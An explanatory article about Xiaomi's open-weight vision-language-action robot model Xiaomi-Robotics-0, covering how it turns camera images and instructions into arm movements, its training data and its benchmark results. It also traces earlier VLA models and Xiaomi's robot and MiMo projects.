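# Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and Xiaomi's entry into open robot models

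## What did Xiaomi release in February 2026, and what is a vision-language-action model?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is an AI model that controls robots. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and turns them into movements of a robot's arms and grippers. Xiaomi, the Chinese company best known for phones, home appliances and electric cars, released the model and the code that runs it on 12 February 2026 for anyone to download.

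Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, announced the model that day on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It has 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, it beat 30 competing models and took the best results on every test in three suites, LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. It also runs in real time on a consumer graphics card, the kind sold for gaming. GMT8 Press (2026) reported that Lei called the work a milestone, said Xiaomi had entered robotics early, and invited talented people to join the robotics team. A technical report with 23 authors went online the next day.

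The comparison with 30 models used only the simulations LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. The team also ran the model on a real two-armed robot, which took apart Lego structures and folded towels.

### What goes in and what comes out

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. For example, when Xiaomi's test robot is told to fold a towel, it picks one out of a tray, flattens it, folds it in half twice and sets it down in a staging area. The robot has two arms with six joints each and three cameras, one on each wrist and one that views the whole scene. The model receives the three images, the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints, and returns numbers that specify where the arms and grippers should go next. The motors carry out those movements, the cameras capture the new scene, and the cycle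 repeats.

The model predicts a short sequence of future movements all at once. Researchers call this sequence an action chunk. In Xiaomi's tests, a chunk held 30 movements and covered one second.

Cloth is hard for robots to handle because a crumpled towel can take more shapes than any programmer could list, and part of it is usually out of sight. On its project page, Xiaomi (2026) describes a robot that flings a towel with one hand to expose a hidden corner and, if it has picked up two towels, puts the extra one back before folding. A conventional industrial robot, which repeats a fixed path, could do neither. Gizmochina, a technology news site, describes the cycle as a closed loop of perception, decision and execution, and reports that Xiaomi regards the combination of seeing, understanding language and acting as the core of "physical intelligence". That is also the name of an American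 company whose models are discussed below. Engineers also use the term "embodied AI" for AI that perceives and acts through a physical body.

### How such a model learns

Most VLA models start as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. Given a photograph of the tray, a VLM can report that the tray holds two towels, one of them blue. It learns to do this from a huge number of images and sentences on the web. It cannot move anything, because its output is text, not the positions a motor needs. Xiaomi started with Qwen3-VL, a VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further so that the complete system also produces movements.

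That further training works mainly by imitation. A person steers a robot remotely through the task (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise p(a | o, ℓ), the probability it assigns to the action chunk a that the person performed next, given the observation o (images and joint positions) and the instruction ℓ. For towel folding alone, Xiaomi's operators recorded 400 hours of demonstrations.

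Developers usually train these models in two phases. Pre-training covers many tasks, many scenes and often many robots. Post-training then adapts the model to a particular robot or task with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of demonstrations. Towel folding shows why both help. Experts seldom fumble, so a model trained only on expert folding learns little about how to recover when it drops a corner. Mixed-quality data includes many recoveries, but a model trained only on that data folds slowly and badly. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) argues on these grounds that a robot model needs both phases, so that it tries to work as an expert would and can correct itself when something goes wrong.

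Training produces a file of parameters, also called weights. A model has open weights if its developer publishes this file for anyone to download, whether or not the training data are public. Xiaomi's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offers several versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, including separate ones for the simulation suites. A laboratory with its own robot can start from one of these files and do only the post-training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

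### Why robot data are scarce

Developers scaled up language models by training them on text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable archive of robot movements exists. Someone has to perform each demonstration in real time, with a working robot and usually a trained operator.

Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose *RT-2* (2023) gave this class of models its name, relied on demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. They doubted that robot data would soon match the billions of words and images used to train the best VLMs. A year later, the largest robot manipulation datasets still held only 100,000 to a million examples, according to *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes an open model from Stanford, Berkeley and several partners. That team went through its 970,000 training demonstrations 27 times, while language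 model training usually goes through its text once or twice.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the words and images used to train a current VLM. The π0 project, which its developers believed to be by far the largest robot learning experiment to date, used a little over 10,000 hours of data in 2024. That is about 14 months of continuous recording, or roughly 1/90,000 of Goldberg's figure. The conversion is crude, since an hour of reading and an hour of towel folding do not teach the same things, but even a large error in it would leave an enormous gap.

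Differences between robots make the shortage worse. An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its own arms, joints, grippers and cameras, and a recording made on one embodiment does not transfer directly to another. The joint angles that bring a long arm to the edge of a table may not bring a shorter arm that far. Developers therefore train one model on recordings from many robots, which is called cross-embodiment training. The largest public pool of such recordings, Open X-Embodiment, contained more than 70 datasets and over two million recorded movement sequences by the time of OpenVLA.

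Evidence from RT-2 suggests that web data can only partly replace robot demonstrations. Web training enabled RT-2 to recognise unfamiliar objects and follow unfamiliar commands, but its physical skills stayed within what the robot data contained. A VLA model trained without demonstrations of folding may therefore recognise a folded towel but be unable to fold one.

So companies pay people to demonstrate tasks. Leiphone's article *给机器人造一座「数据工厂」* ("Building a data factory for robots", 2026) describes Indian factory workers who wear head cameras while they assemble and sort, and Tesla staff who repeatedly pick up cups, wipe tables and draw curtains in helmets fitted with cameras. In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Goldberg instead favours using conventional engineering to get robots working in commercial settings,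 where they can collect data as they work. When Xiaomi presented a successor model in July, it said that scarce data had limited the size of robot models more than anything else. By then Xiaomi (2026) had assembled 100,000 hours of recordings, ten times the π0 figure but still only about 11 years' worth.

### From RT-2 to π0.5

The history of VLA models begins in July 2023 with RT-2, whose developers made a VLM produce movements by writing them as text. They divided the range of each movement, such as a shift of the gripper to the left or a turn of the wrist, into 256 numbered steps, so that a complete action became a short string of numbers. The VLM then learned to output those strings as it would output a sentence. This allowed the robot to use knowledge the VLM had learned from the web. Asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, RT-2 could choose a rock. The largest version had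 55 billion parameters, ran on Google's cloud computers and produced only one to three actions per second, and Brohan and colleagues did not make it available to other laboratories. OpenVLA, which followed in June 2024, also wrote actions as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, but it had 7 billion parameters, and its developers published the weights, the code and the robot data. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, calls it the first fully open VLA model of its size. Over 29 tasks, the OpenVLA team measured a success rate 16.5 percentage points above that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2; the review more cautiously describes the two as a match. OpenVLA managed about six actions per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. In October 2024 Physical Intelligence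 introduced π0 (pronounced "pi zero"), which generates smooth movements instead of numbered steps, and in April 2025 the same company's π0.5 extended the method to homes that the robot had never entered.

The two π models matter most for Xiaomi, since Xiaomi-Robotics-0 follows their general design. In π0, a VLM with 3 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a much smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", generates the movements. The action expert uses flow matching, a training method in which a model learns to turn random noise step by step into a valid output, here a chunk of 50 movements. Because the output is continuous, the model does not have to round each movement to one of 256 steps, and because it arrives in chunks, the robot can receive up to 50 commands per second. Six commands per second may be enough to move a block across a table,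 but handling cloth needs finer control. In the main demonstration by Black and colleagues, a robot fetched clothes from a dryer, carried them to a table in a hamper and folded them one by one.

Physical Intelligence pre-trained π0 on its own data from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, plus all of Open X-Embodiment. It later published the model's code and weights. In its own experiments, 1 to 20 hours of new demonstrations were enough to adapt π0 to a variety of tasks, though the company warned that other users' results might differ. If others get similar results, a small laboratory can build on a model that it could not have trained itself.

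π0 had not been shown to work in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers usually tested VLA models in places that closely resembled the training data, so a robot that folded well in one laboratory might fail in a new kitchen. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, addressed this by varying the sources of training data. They had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing chores in real homes. The rest of the data came from other kinds of robots, laboratory tasks, images and text on the web, and people who talked a robot through a chore one instruction at a time. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. The finished model first generates a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it. A wheeled robot using the model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that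 were not in the training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. Its developers believed that no robot system trained end to end had done this before.

Xiaomi's team chose π0.5 as the outside model for comparison in its Lego and towel tests. It could do so because Physical Intelligence, an American company, had published the model's weights. Xiaomi's engineers followed the company's instructions to adapt it to their own robot. π0.5 was ten months old by February 2026, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) presented a newer Physical Intelligence model in *π0.7* that April.

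### A model without a robot

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is software, and Xiaomi launched no robot product in February. Anyone who downloaded it had to supply the arms, the cameras and, for any new task, the demonstrations. Stuff (2026), a South African technology magazine, noted the day after the announcement that Xiaomi had shown a humanoid robot called CyberOne in 2022 and had been fairly quiet about robots since.

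Xiaomi did have humanoid robots at work, though on a small scale. Less than three weeks after the release, Lei Jun wrote that some had begun trial operations in the company's car factory, where they loaded nuts at an assembly station and moved boxes of material. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) quotes him as crediting progress built on Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and planning to have large numbers of such robots in Xiaomi's factories within five years. Neither the trials nor the plan involved selling robots.

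## How did a maker of phones and appliances come to build a robot model?

When Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-0, it had been building walking robots for four and a half years and publishing AI models for about ten months. The robot model drew less on this work than one might expect. Xiaomi tested it on a pair of robot arms rather than on its robot dog or humanoid, and built it on a vision-language model from Alibaba even though it had several of its own.

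### CyberDog and CyberOne

Xiaomi launched CyberDog, its first four-legged robot, in August 2021. It could move at up to 3.2 metres per second, carry 3 kg, do backflips and follow its owner around obstacles, according to TechloMedia (2021). AI Business (2021) reported that it had 11 sensors and a small Nvidia computer, and that it cost 9,999 yuan, then about $1,540. Spot, a similar robot dog from the American company Boston Dynamics, cost $74,500. Xiaomi limited the first release to 1,000 units.

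CyberDog was a real product, and The Robot Report described its intended buyers as research engineers and hobbyists who wanted to program a walking robot but could not afford a Spot. It added that Xiaomi would learn how to develop, manufacture and support such a machine. Xiaomi (2021) published the robot's software under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets others reuse and sell the code, except for a few packages such as the one for its voice assistant, Xiaoai. Xiaomi's Huang told Canonical, the company behind CyberDog's Ubuntu operating system, that open source was "core" to the project because it ensured compatibility and growth. The launch announcement, which TechPowerUp reprinted, also promised a developer community and a robotics laboratory. Xiaomi had therefore already published the code of one robot project before it did so again in 2026.

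On 11 August 2022, Lei Jun appeared on stage with CyberOne, a humanoid robot 177 cm tall and weighing 52 kg. According to the Manila Bulletin (2022), he said that Xiaomi Robotics Lab had developed all of the robot's AI and mechanics itself. CyberOne had 21 degrees of freedom, meaning 21 independent ways to move its joints. Input reported Xiaomi's claims that the robot could distinguish 45 classes of human emotion and 85 kinds of sound, and build a three-dimensional model of its surroundings.

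Ubergizmo (2022) called CyberOne's walking rigid and timid, but thought the robot could serve Xiaomi as a platform for experiments. Lei said that each CyberOne would cost 600,000 to 700,000 yuan, 60 to 70 times the price of CyberDog. Developers could order a CyberDog but not the humanoid, and Engadget's *Xiaomi beats Tesla to building a working robot* concluded that mass production was a long way off, if it ever came.

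In August 2023 Xiaomi put a second robot dog, with 19 sensors, on sale in China for 12,999 yuan. It was the one clear exception to the quiet years that Stuff noted after CyberOne. Xiaomi's engineers could simulate more than 30,000 repetitions of each action in training, according to Domus' *CyberDog 2 is a step toward a new generation of robot pets* (2023).

These machines gave Xiaomi experience with motors, sensors and walking. But a robot dog without arms cannot provide the demonstrations from which a VLA model learns to handle objects. For Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Xiaomi combined public collections of robot recordings, such as DROID, with demonstrations that its own operators recorded for the Lego and towel tasks. Xiaomi lists no recordings from CyberDog or CyberOne. Experience and intent therefore link the early robots to the 2026 model, but published sources do not show how much of the experience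 carried over.

### The MiMo models

The second line of work began in April 2025 with MiMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Xiaomi's language model group, LLM-Core, designed it for mathematics and programming and trained it from scratch on about 25 trillion tokens. In the second of three stages, mathematics and code made up about 70% of the text. The group then used reinforcement learning on 130,000 problems whose answers a program could check, reinforcing the attempts that passed. *MiMo* (2025) reports a score of 55.4 on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, 4.7 points above OpenAI's o1-mini. MiMo-7B was weaker in general knowledge. On C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, the version without reinforcement learning scored 68.7, compared with 81.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

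MiMo-7B could not process images. Two months later the group added that ability in MiMo-VL-7B, which has three parts. An encoder converts an image into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector translates those numbers into a form a language model can use, and the language model produces the answer. The group first trained only the projector, then the projector and the encoder together, and finally all three parts. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a general-purpose model that can read charts, follow videos and find buttons on a computer screen. The model beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 35 of 40 tests.

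The language part was MiMo-7B, but the image encoder came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. So Xiaomi was already building on Alibaba's work in its own model family eight months before the robot model appeared.

MiMo-VL, Xiaomi's own vision-language model, became the starting point for more specialised models. One of them, MiMo-VL-Miloco-7B, interprets video of rooms and hand gestures for smart homes. Its developers initialised every part of it with MiMo-VL's weights, according to *Xiaomi MiMo-VL-Miloco Technical Report* (2025).

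The main MiMo line moved towards much larger models. MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, has 309 billion parameters, about 66 times as many as Xiaomi-Robotics-0. It uses only 15 billion of them for any one token, because most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and activate eight at a time. Xiaomi built it for fast reasoning and for agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, rather than for robots. It solved 73.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi's announcement, *MiMo-V2-Flash*, put its running cost at 2.5% of that of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

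Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. MiMo-7B has the same licence, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo-7B-RL-Zero* page on Hugging Face, as does MiMo-VL-7B, according to the software company Voxel51's model catalogue.

In September 2026 Xiaomi released the open models MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which process images as well as text and add three-dimensional spatial reasoning. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported that the Pro version scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 53 for the leading closed models, and was the highest-ranked open model at the time by Xiaomi's comparison.

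### MiMo-Embodied and what counts as a first

The closest forerunner of the robot model is MiMo-Embodied, which Xiaomi released in November 2025. It has 7 billion parameters, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-Embodied-7B* page lists an MIT licence. It is a version of MiMo-VL trained further for both indoor robots and cars on the road. Xiaomi's Embodied Intelligence Team, which developed it, called it the first open vision-language model to combine the two.

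MiMo-VL did well on general tests but needed that further training for robotics. It lost to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six of eight tests that ask where to grasp or place an object, or what a robot should do next. The team first trained it on data about objects, spaces and plans, then added driving data, then examples of written reasoning, and finished with reinforcement learning. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 47.7 to 63.7 on robot-related tests and from 32.7 to 63.4 on driving tests. Training on driving data alone lowered the robot-related average to 44.5. Training on both kinds of data at once, rather than in stages, produced averages of 59.2 on robot-related tests and 55.2 on driving tests. The two fields can therefore help each other, but in this experiment the gain depended on how the team combined them.

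MiMo-Embodied comes first on ten of 17 robot-related benchmarks in the team's own tables, so the abstract overstates the results when it claims new records across the 17. On ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes, MiMo-Embodied scored 46.75 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.02.

For robot tasks, MiMo-Embodied marks locations on images rather than outputting movements. In one demonstration, it was told to pick up the third orange from the left in one row and place it between the oranges in another. It had to count along the row to find the orange and work out what "between" meant in that picture. It then marked points on the image to show where to grasp the orange and where to put it down. In a second demonstration, it was told to water the plants in the study. It marked an area on a floor plan for the robot to drive to, then marked both plant pots in the robot's camera image.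 In each case, another system has to convert the points into joint movements, because they don't specify how to bend an elbow or how fast to close a gripper.

Cars are a partial exception. After extra training, MiMo-Embodied could predict a car's path over the next four seconds from a single front-camera image, the car's current state and a command such as "turn left". In the two best-scoring versions, a separate network generated the path by diffusion, a method that gradually removes noise, guided by what the vision-language model had extracted from the image. The better version scored 91.0 on NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, compared with 90.4 for ReCogDrive, the competing system whose method it borrowed. Xiaomi had therefore tried the basic arrangement on cars before it released Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which similarly uses a vision-language model to guide a network that generates movement,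 but for robot arms.

GizChina's *From smartphones to robots* calls Xiaomi-Robotics-0 the company's first large-scale open-source VLA model. The description is fair, because Xiaomi's earlier model could indicate where a robot should act but could not move its arms. Other developers' VLA models, including OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, were already public.

### Why Alibaba's model and not MiMo?

The Embodied Intelligence Team ended its report on MiMo-Embodied with a plan to develop VLA models, "building on the capabilities" of that model. Less than three months later Xiaomi released a VLA model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct instead. In the main text of the new model's technical report, Xiaomi gives no reason for this choice and does not mention MiMo.

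Better understanding of physical scenes doesn't obviously explain why the robotics team used Qwen3-VL-4B rather than Xiaomi's own MiMo-Embodied. The team scored Qwen3-VL-4B at 40.0 on ERQA, almost seven points below the score that the Embodied Intelligence Team reported for MiMo-Embodied. The gap favours Xiaomi's model, but its size is uncertain because the teams reported the scores in separate documents and may have run the test differently.

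Model size is a more plausible reason. MiMo-VL, MiMo-VL-Miloco and MiMo-Embodied all have 7 billion parameters, while the Alibaba model has about 4 billion. A larger model generally needs more memory and takes longer to compute each output, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to control a robot in real time from a gaming graphics card. Xiaomi could have trained a smaller MiMo, but a good small model was already available for free. This is an inference from the published sizes, and Xiaomi's report does not give this explanation.

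Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is not built on a MiMo model, so its release is weak evidence that Xiaomi's investment in language models feeds directly into its robots. The MiMo project may still have contributed people, computing infrastructure or training experience.

### The people behind the model

The technical report appears under the name "Xiaomi Robotics" and lists its 23 authors alphabetically, without naming a leader. Xiaomi's other projects appear under different team names: Xiaomi Robotics Lab for CyberOne, LLM-Core for the main MiMo models, and the Embodied Intelligence Team for MiMo-Embodied. Fuli Luo, the corresponding author of the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, is not among the 23.

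The names suggest separate groups, but there are signs of contact. Hangjun Ye, one of the 23, also co-wrote the paper on RoboAfford++, a data set for teaching robots where to grasp and where to go. The Embodied Intelligence Team cites RoboAfford++ in its report on MiMo-Embodied.

Lei Jun's February invitation to join the robotics team fits the company's wider recruiting. On its robotics website, Xiaomi says it wants to build general-purpose robots and is looking for researchers who also have the engineering skills to train very large models. It describes the goal as a "true embodied brain" for robots. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is the oldest entry on the site's research list, which omits CyberDog and CyberOne.

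## How does the model turn images and an instruction into movement?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 divides the work between two networks, as π0 does. Its VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network, the diffusion transformer (DiT), then generates the action chunk.

### From camera images to a KV cache

When the robot receives an instruction to fold a towel, Qwen3-VL first converts the camera images and the words into tokens. Like MiMo-VL, it consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The Alibaba Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder with 300 million parameters and a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token. The language model processes the image and word tokens together, layer by layer. Its first three layers also receive features from three depths of the image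 encoder, which provide both fine detail and broader content.

In every layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for each token, both of which are lists of numbers. In a step called attention, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to each of the other tokens, then adds the value to them in proportion to that relevance. A chatbot stores the keys and values in a "KV cache" as it writes, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new word.

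Xiaomi instead uses the cache as the DiT's only source of information about the scene and the task. The DiT's tokens look up the keys and values that the VLM computed from the images and the instruction. The two networks do not exchange text, and unlike π0.5, the model does not write out a subtask first.

Xiaomi limited the DiT to 16 layers to save computing time. The DiT uses the cache from the VLM's last 16 layers. Its input starts with a "sink" token, which has no content from the scene and helps stabilise attention. A token for the robot's joint positions follows, and then one token for each movement in the chunk. There are 30 movement tokens on the real robot, and 10 or 4 in the simulations. Each movement token can attend to the ones before it, so the tenth movement depends on the first nine. A later training phase changes this pattern so that the robot can keep moving while the model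 computes.

### From noise to an action chunk

At the start of a prediction, the 30 movement tokens hold random numbers. For each number, the DiT outputs a velocity, which specifies in which direction and how fast the number should change. The model changes the numbers accordingly and repeats this until it has a usable action chunk. Flow matching is the method that trains the DiT to output the right velocities. Xiaomi uses this loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

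L(θ) = ‖ v_θ(o, ℓ, s, ã, τ) − u ‖²  with  ã = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the action chunk that a person performed in the demonstration.
- ε is random noise of the same size as a, drawn from a normal distribution.
- τ is a number from 0 to 0.999 that fixes the mixture of noise and demonstration. At τ = 0 there is only noise, and near τ = 1 almost only demonstration.
- ã is that mixture, and the DiT receives it as input.
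- o, ℓ and s are the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions.
- v_θ is the velocity that the DiT outputs, and θ stands for its parameters.
- u is the correct velocity. On the straight line from noise to demonstration it equals a − ε.
- ‖ ‖² means that the differences are squared and added up.

Suppose the chunk contains a single number, the sideways position of the gripper, and the person moved it to a = 0.8. Training draws the noise ε = −0.4 and picks τ = 0.25. The mixture is then ã = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct velocity is u = 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the DiT outputs 1.0, the loss is (1.0 − 1.2)² = 0.04, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the output closer to 1.2. Over many demonstrations, draws of noise and values of τ, the DiT learns to output a good velocity from any mixture.

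When the robot is working, the model starts from fresh noise, without a demonstration to aim at, and takes five steps from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Each step adds a fifth of the velocity that the DiT outputs. In the example, noise of −0.4 and a velocity of 1.2 produce −0.16, 0.08, 0.32, 0.56 and finally 0.80. The images and the instruction stay the same throughout, so the VLM runs only once per chunk, while the smaller DiT runs five times.

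With a constant velocity, one large step would work as well as several. Several steps are necessary because people perform the same task in different ways, which makes the velocity change along the way. If half of the demonstrations move past a cup on the right, at +1, and half on the left, at −1, a squared loss pushes the DiT towards the average of all velocities that fit its input. At τ = 0 the input is pure noise and contains no information about the side, so the average velocity leads to 0, where the cup is. A perfectly trained DiT that started at 0.3 and took one full step would end there. With five steps, the formula gives 0.24, 0.20, 0.20, 0.43 and 1.00. As τ grows, a value slightly to the right becomes stronger evidence that the chunk belongs with the right-hand demonstrations, so the velocity shifts towards +1. From −0.3 the same DiT would end at −1, so the random starting point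 determines the side on which the gripper passes, and it misses the cup in both cases.

### What Xiaomi trained it on

The training data consists of about 200 million timesteps (single moments) from robot recordings and more than 80 million samples that pair images with text. Some of the robot data comes from public collections, and some from Xiaomi's own operators, who recorded 338 hours of Lego disassembly and 400 hours of towel folding.

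Xiaomi does not give the recording rate for these two tasks, but it aligns all sensor readings to 30 time points per second when it runs the robot. If its operators recorded at that rate, the 738 hours contain 738 × 3,600 × 30, or about 80 million timesteps, which is 40% of all the robot data. At half that rate, the share would be 20%. Either way, the two tasks that Xiaomi later used for its real-robot tests made up a large part of the robot data in the supposedly broad pre-training.

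The same conversion gives a total of about 1,850 hours, less than a fifth of what Physical Intelligence used for π0. This figure is rough because public collections may use other rates. Pre-training went through the data repeatedly, with 40,000 steps of 32,768 examples each, or about 1.3 billion examples in total.

The image and text data serve a different purpose, which is to keep the VLM able to understand pictures and answer questions. Some come from general web collections. Xiaomi made others from the robot recordings, because cameras on a robot's wrist produce close-up, oddly angled pictures that are rare on the web. The samples cover four kinds of task:

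- finding a named object in an image, with labels that Xiaomi cross-checked using three separate detection programs
- answering questions about an image
- describing an image
- reasoning about a robot's task, for example planning its stages or predicting the path of a point in the image.

Existing VLMs wrote or rewrote many of the answers in the training data, and Xiaomi cites Qwen3-VL for the rewriting. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 started from Qwen3-VL, so it learned partly from answers in that model's style. This probably helped it stay close to Qwen3-VL, although Xiaomi did not test this.

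### Several proposals, one correction

Pre-training has two steps. In the first, before the DiT exists, Xiaomi trains the VLM to predict movements. The cup problem recurs here, because a network with a single output would learn to output the average of the demonstrations.

For this step Xiaomi adopted a method from the University of California, Berkeley, that Qi, Wang and colleagues developed for humanoid robots in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025). The network proposes several action chunks at once and predicts how far each will be from the demonstration. Training then corrects only the closest proposal. For example, if the network proposes to pass the cup 8 cm to the left, 1 cm to the right or 7 cm to the right, and the person in the demonstration passed it 10 cm to the right, the proposals are off by 18, 9 and 3 cm. Training moves only the third towards 10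 cm. If the next demonstration passes 10 cm to the left, training corrects the first proposal because it is now the closest. Over time, one proposal specialises in the right-hand route and another in the left, so none has to be a compromise between the two. The network also learns to predict the errors of 18, 9 and 3 cm, so that it can later rank its proposals without a demonstration.

Qi and colleagues tried this with a humanoid that picked up a plate, passed it from one hand to the other and put it in a dishwasher rack. The network made five proposals at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted score. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with three when it picked a proposal at random and none when it averaged all five. A diffusion model and a conventional network with a single output each succeeded five times. With ten attempts per method, the difference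 between seven and five could easily be luck, but averaging clearly failed. One proposal dominated while the robot reached for the plate and handed it over, and another dominated while it grasped.

Xiaomi changed the measure of distance between a proposal and the demonstration to the sum of the absolute differences instead of the squared ones. More importantly, its robot never carries out the proposals. They serve only to train the VLM to compute keys and values that contain what a movement generator needs. Xiaomi published no comparison with a version that skips this step, so how much it helps is unknown. The company kept the method for the successor model it presented in July, and says it made training converge faster there.

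During this first step, Xiaomi mixes in one sample of the image and text data for every six from the robot recordings. In the second step, it removes the tokens for the proposals, freezes the VLM, and trains the DiT from scratch with the flow-matching loss. Freezing keeps the VLM's parameters fixed, so the corrections for the untrained DiT's large errors don't alter them. The VLM can therefore lose abilities only in the first step of pre-training.

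### Does the model match Qwen3-VL?

Training a network on a new task tends to damage its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In a VLA model, the VLM can lose its web knowledge this way. To measure the damage, Xiaomi gave ten standard image-and-text tests to its VLM after pre-training and to the original Qwen3-VL-4B. A version that Xiaomi trained without any image-and-text data scored 0.0 on all ten.

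| Test | What it covers | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Qwen3-VL-4B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | reasoning about physical scenes | 40.8 | 40.0 | +0.8 |
| SEED-Bench | detailed image understanding | 78.6 | 78.8 | −0.2 |
| POPE | whether an object is in the picture | 88.5 | 89.7 | −1.2 |
| AI2D | scientific diagrams | 78.7 | 81.6 | −2.9 |
| MMBench | general ability | 84.4 | 88.7 | −4.3 |
| MME | perception and cognition | 81.8 | 87.1 | −5.3 |
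| MMMU | expert questions in many subjects | 46.2 | 51.7 | −5.5 |
| TextVQA | reading text in photographs | 72.0 | 78.0 | −6.0 |
| ScienceQA | school science | 79.4 | 92.7 | −13.3 |
| ChartQA | reading charts | 59.2 | 76.8 | −17.6 |

Over all ten tests, the model averages 71.0, down from Qwen's 76.5, and on charts it lost nearly a quarter of Qwen's score. Xiaomi's claim on its project page that the model "matches the performance of the underlying pre-trained VLM" holds for the first three rows, but not for the tests as a whole. In the technical report, Xiaomi more carefully claims a match on "several" tests and says the model trails slightly on most, though "slightly" doesn't fit the last two rows. MolmoAct, another VLA model that trains on image and text data, came much closer to Qwen on ScienceQA, with a score of 91.1, but Xiaomi-Robotics-0 beat it on the other nine tests.

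Xiaomi highlights its 0.8-point gain on ERQA and tentatively attributes it to the training samples made from robot recordings. ERQA has 400 questions, so the gain amounts to about three more correct answers. A single score on a test of that size varies by about 2.4 points by chance, so the gain isn't evidence of improvement. Still, it is good that the score didn't fall, since ERQA is the test closest to a robot's work. The drops on ScienceQA and ChartQA correspond to roughly 270 and 440 questions, which is far too many to be chance.

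Some of that loss may be due to the form of the answers. The failures Xiaomi shows include mistakes in calculating with figures from crowded charts, but also counting questions where the model wrote the number as a word when the test expected a digit. Xiaomi doesn't report how common each kind was. A robot that folds towels has little use for charts, but the lower TextVQA score might matter for one that has to read a label or a display.

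Xiaomi measured the scores for Qwen3-VL-4B itself, and some differ a good deal from Alibaba's. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives the model 84.6 on ChartQA, 67.4 on MMMU and 41.3 on ERQA. Its score of 83.9 on the English version of MMBench is lower than Xiaomi's. Differences in question wording or scoring could explain this. Xiaomi's figures are the better basis for comparison if it tested both models in the same way. Alibaba's figures mainly show that a one-point gap means little, since the gain on ERQA becomes a loss of half a point when measured against them.

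### What a score of zero measures

Ignorance alone does not explain the zeros of the version without image and text data, because random guessing would have scored higher. Several of the tests are multiple-choice, and guessing among four letters would get about 25% right. On POPE, which has 9,000 yes-or-no questions, guessing would get about 50%. To score 0 on POPE, a model must either pick the wrong answer every time, which would require it to identify the right one, or produce nothing that the scoring program accepts as an answer.

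Other experiments point to the second explanation. In *ChatVLA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier Qwen model on robot data alone, and it also scored 0 on every test. When they asked it a question, it only produced what they call "murmuring". *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model built on Qwen3-VL-4B, the VLM Xiaomi used, could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even without an image in the prompt. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether such a model recognises a towel, because the model can no longer reply.

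Zhou and colleagues showed that some of the knowledge survives. They added short text explanations, built from similar templates, to the robot data, and the scores rose well above 0. These explanations of robot tasks could hardly have taught the model to answer general questions about images. Practice in producing text probably restored its access to knowledge it still had. The researchers call this apparent loss "spurious forgetting".

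π0.5, which also trained on image and text data, is an intermediate case. In Xiaomi's comparison it scored 21.5 on SEED-Bench, which is about what guessing would yield, and 0 on POPE. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, found that π0.5 responds to a kitchen scene with fitting words such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot", but not with a coherent description. *Actions as Language* (2025) concludes from similarly low scores that mixing in such data is no guaranteed cure for forgetting.

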